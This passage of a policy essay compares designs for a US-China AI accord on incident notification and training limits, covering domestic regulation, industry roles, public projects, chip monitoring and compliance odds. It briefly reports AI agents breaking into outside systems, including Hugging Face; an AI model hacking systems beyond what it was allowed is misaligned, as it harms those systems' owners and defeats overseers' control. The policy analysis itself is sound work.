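Another approach is for each country to regulate its own developers and for the accord to link the two systems. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out steps for doing this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Companies would first have to notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for permission, as the operators of nuclear power stations do. Auditors would check how the largest data centres were being used, and regulators could eventually block the release of a model that failed its tests. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy advanced chips in large numbers.

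Belfield would then create an international agency to align the national systems and monitor them. Governments would mostly have to check one another's regulators, which is less intrusive than checking one another's companies. Civil aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, which inspect the airlines.

Some developers also want domestic rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In an order that month, Trump only asked companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

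Congress may never pass the necessary law. The historian Niall Ferguson reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, and that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year. The three bills now before Congress have not passed, although 76 per cent of Americans in one poll wanted AI regulated.

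Diplomats can negotiate before Congress legislates. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before it passed the law to implement it. Many treaties take effect only when each government has notified the other that its domestic procedures are complete. The United States and China could agree on those terms to a full duty to report, and in the meantime promise to tell each other about the serious incidents they know of.

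Linking the Chinese and American systems would be harder than linking two aviation authorities, because China's registration tests grew out of controls on speech, while the American bills are mainly about dangerous capabilities. This difference matters less for the notification promise, because the two regulators would need the same definition of a serious incident and the same reporting form but could disagree about almost everything else.

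### Giving companies a formal role

Developers could also take part in the accord directly without signing it. Each could name an office that answers urgent questions at any hour, and their engineers could sit on a joint technical committee. The International Labour Organization is a precedent for giving private parties a formal place in diplomacy. Since 1919, each member has sent four delegates to its conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately.

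The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides some of the machinery on the American side. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
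3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they kept these promises, a government official could ask several people about an incident, at least one of whom would not work for the company.

Some state legislators would give the companies an even larger role. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main sponsors of three state AI laws asked the developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately and to work together until safety research had overtaken capabilities development. Such an agreement would run into the antitrust problem unless a government approved it.

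Critics doubt that companies can be trusted with such a role. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts that Trump praised the signatories' "tremendous self-policing" on the same day that the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks the industry should not regulate itself, especially if a company that is winning the race leads the effort.

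The nuclear power industry offers a possible model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the newly created Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. Ferguson cites the political scientist Andy Hall's four conditions for making such arrangements work: independent experts, consequences for staying out, wide participation, and an outside authority, such as a regulator, insurer or court, that can act on the results. For the institute, that authority was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down.

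The White House accord meets the first condition on paper and partly meets the third. Nobody has announced a penalty for leaving, and no regulator enforces it. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's description is more accurate for the incident channel. The companies can supply facts faster than anyone else, but someone outside them has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

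### Bringing development under a public project

If private ownership is the problem, the state could take over AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable humans. Belfield proposes a gentler version, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow gradually, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally make agreements with adversaries.

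Either version would shorten the chain of command, since the president could order a project's director to report an accident or halt a training run. Belfield also expects a joint project to be more secure and legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single country.

But the Commission and Belfield want nearly opposite things. The Commission's stated purpose was to race for the technology. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race could be disastrous because a rival could win, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, so a US government crash programme could provoke the race it was meant to win. A secret government laboratory would also look much more like a weapons programme to China's military than a company that sells chatbots would.

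Cost is another obstacle to a government takeover, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Buying just these two companies at those prices would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year.

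A partnership could avoid most of that cost if the government took over only the largest training runs and left the companies to sell the resulting models. Belfield's proposal is roughly this, with frontier training concentrated at a few highly secure sites. A limit on training would be easier to keep because there would be very few sites to watch, but notification might get worse. A government that owned the project would be embarrassed by its accidents and could classify them, much as the Soviet government at first concealed the accident at its Chernobyl reactor. It would also lose the outside pressure that a company feels from customers, journalists and regulators.

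### Regulating chips and data centres

The last design would control the hardware that developers need to train models and mostly ignore the models themselves. It is best suited to limiting training because the hardware is scarce and comes from very few suppliers. Belfield points out that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

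The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until someone can show it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would measure training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations the chips carry out.

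| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban is strict enough to rule out training models like DeepSeek's R1, which used about four times the permitted computation, or OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which used about twenty times. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones of that size. The draft also bans clusters outside monitored buildings if they are equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips running at a good speed would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use to someone cheating alone.

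Because better methods can improve AI without more chips, the draft would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. They accept these losses because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. A reader who thinks extinction is much less likely will find the losses far too great, but could still use the draft's verification methods with a looser limit. Belfield, for example, notes that regulators have tended to start extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level of the proposed ban.

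#### Checking what the chips are doing

To enforce any such limit, inspectors first have to find the chips and then find out what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the first task could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far away the chip is. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

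Finding out what the chips are used for is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could check it by repeating some of the calculations on computers both governments trusted. If the register accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would be left for a secret training run. An accord could also restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still send the small amounts of text needed to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that training requires.

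A serious weakness of these methods is that a cheat could split one large training run between many smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Most of their technical methods also need years of development. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access, interviews and whistleblower protection could make up for some of what the technology cannot yet do, if the governments really want the agreement to work.

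Private companies would still be involved, because they own most of the data centres. The US government would need a law to let inspectors into an Amazon or Microsoft site, just as it would for an OpenAI laboratory. The advantage is that inspectors would examine buildings and machines, and might learn less about the models themselves.

#### The conflict with export controls

Washington already regulates chips, but it does so to hold China back. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept those controls out of the September talks.

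Leaving chip export controls out of the accord makes sense for an incident channel, which works the same way whatever chips each side has. It probably would not work for a limit on training. Beijing would be opening its data centres to inspectors from a country that was trying to keep those data centres small, and could fairly suspect the inspections were meant to catch chip smugglers. Belfield would make access to chips the reward for joining, but Anthropic would probably see that as giving away the main American advantage.

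### Talking without signing anything

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, thinks the governments should avoid all of these agreements. Its *AI Dialogue with China* recommends regular talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but no binding limits. The institute argues that a country that keeps an unverifiable agreement loses ground to one that breaks it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

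Both examples are weaker than they look. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty, so its rivals had warning. For much of the treaty's life, the United States also built fewer ships than it was allowed, and Congress's reluctance to pay for them limited the fleet at least as much as the treaty did. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, so the convention required the United States to give up little that it had not already given up by choice. The Soviet case does show that a government can hide a banned programme for years when nobody may inspect it, which is a strong argument against an unverified limit on AI training.

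The concern that an agreement would constrain American AI development while Beijing ignored it is a poor argument against signing a promise to notify. Writing down who must answer, and how fast, doesn't constrain development. If Beijing ignored the promise, Washington would miss some warnings, as it would without the promise. R Street praises the Cold War hotline as a model of useful dialogue, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline with a signed agreement.

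The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, takes a position between R Street and the drafters of treaties. IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. Neither step would commit the United States to a limit, but both would make one possible sooner if the two governments later decided they needed it. Most of the methods take years to develop, so the preparation is worth starting early.

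### How the number of companies matters

People worry about the number of developers because full compliance can become less likely as more parties join an agreement. Suppose each party complies with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that two parties both comply is 0.95², or about 90 per cent, while the chance that ten all comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For ten parties to be as reliable as two, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99.

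This calculation makes an agreement between two governments that own their weapons look much safer than one that depends on ten companies, but it relies on two assumptions that are often wrong.

Companies in the same country answer to the same regulator, so they tend to comply or cheat together rather than independently. Suppose a regulator does its job 90 per cent of the time, and every company then complies. The other 10 per cent of the time, the regulator fails and each company has a 50 per cent chance of complying. Each company's overall chance of complying is 95 per cent. If there are many companies, the chance that all of them comply is much higher than if each complied independently at that rate.

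| Arrangement | Chance that everyone complies |
|---|---|
| Two parties, deciding independently | 90% |
| Ten companies, deciding independently | 60% |
| Ten companies under one regulator | 90% |
| Five companies in each of two countries, each country with its own regulator | 82% |

A competent regulator can therefore remove most of the disadvantage of having many companies. When the regulator fails, however, about half of its companies break the rules at once. Competition can also spread violations, because a developer that learns a rival has secretly exceeded a limit has a strong reason to do the same. The government itself may also cheat by telling its regulator to ignore violations.

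The assumption that every company has to comply is also doubtful. It is roughly true of a cap on training, because a single company that ignores the cap could build the dangerous model it was meant to prevent. But a notification agreement is still useful if one company stays silent, because the government still receives warnings from the others. If each of ten developers would report a serious incident 95 per cent of the time, the government will hear of about 95 per cent of incidents, and the number of developers makes no difference. If one of the ten reports nothing, the government may miss more than a tenth of incidents, since a careless company is likely to have more accidents and also to be worse at reporting them.

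The 0.95 figure is illustrative, and governments do not always reach it. If two governments each had a 77 per cent chance of being on time (the average for countries making chemical declarations for 2023), and those chances were independent, both would be on time about 60 per cent of the time.

### What the developers want

How likely a company is to comply depends largely on what it would lose by complying. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder, their main argument was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow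 down alone, and that nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. All the developers might be safer if they slowed down together, but each one benefits from continuing, whatever the others do. The usual solution is an enforceable agreement, which lets each developer slow down without falling behind its competitors. If the employees are right about their industry, some companies would welcome a limit that they would never adopt alone.

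Employees cannot commit their employers, but some executives agree with them. Amodei signed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI also paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may be used to build more powerful AI. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

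Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was a real sacrifice for the company but did little for anyone else. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. This is roughly the result to expect in a prisoner's dilemma when one company slows down alone.

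The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Trump's adviser Sacks called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry gaining control of its own regulation, often to keep out competitors. A commentary from Fudan University also looks for the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy ideas.

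The charge has some merit. Karpf notes that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader. Large companies can also afford auditors more easily than small ones. But the rules would apply to Anthropic too, and the proposed waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. Start-ups that can't afford a frontier training run would escape much of the burden. The charge is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the thresholds for a limit on training. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report break-ins, which would give no developer an obvious advantage.

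The financial interests on the other side are enormous. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market is in companies whose value depends on expectations about AI. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing the path to a $2 trillion valuation. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company still sought at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI as a company endorsed the employees' statement, yet its president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, the fund that campaigns against AI rules.

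Some executives who support a slowdown are probably sincere, but their support has hardly been tested. Most of them support a limit that would bind all their rivals, including the Chinese ones, and no such limit is on offer. A better test would be whether they support a specific bill that would be expensive for their own company.

### The designs applied to the two promises

| Design | Warning of serious incidents | Limiting training |
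|---|---|---|
| Cover only what states own | Works for military accidents; misses private developers | Covers very little, because companies train most models |
| Pass domestic law first | Strong, if the law covers internal testing | Possible, if a regulator can stop a training run |
| Give companies a formal role | Provides facts quickly; needs someone to check them | Weak, because rivals profit from cheating and may break antitrust law by agreeing |
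| Create a public project | Gives officials direct access; tempts them to hide accidents | Strong, if the project is not itself a race |
| Regulate chips and data centres | Hardly helps | The best way to check compliance, though easier to evade as methods improve |
| Talk without signing | Lets a government warn; obliges nobody to | None |

For notification, combining domestic law with a formal role for companies looks best. The law would require developers to report incidents and protect those that did, and their engineers would be available to explain what the model had done. Chip monitoring would add almost nothing, because an agent can hack into a hospital's computers using a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. The governments also don't need to wait for a public project, which would take years to build.

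They could also introduce this combination in stages. At first, each government would promise only to pass on the serious incidents it knew about, and developers would name contacts who could answer technical questions. Once both countries had adequate reporting laws, the governments could promise to take all reasonable steps to discover incidents.

A limit on training also needs domestic law, and it needs chip monitoring because neither government would rely on the other's regulator alone. It would have to cover other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. Notification does not have this problem, because Beijing can use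 a warning about an OpenAI agent whether or not France or India has joined the accord.
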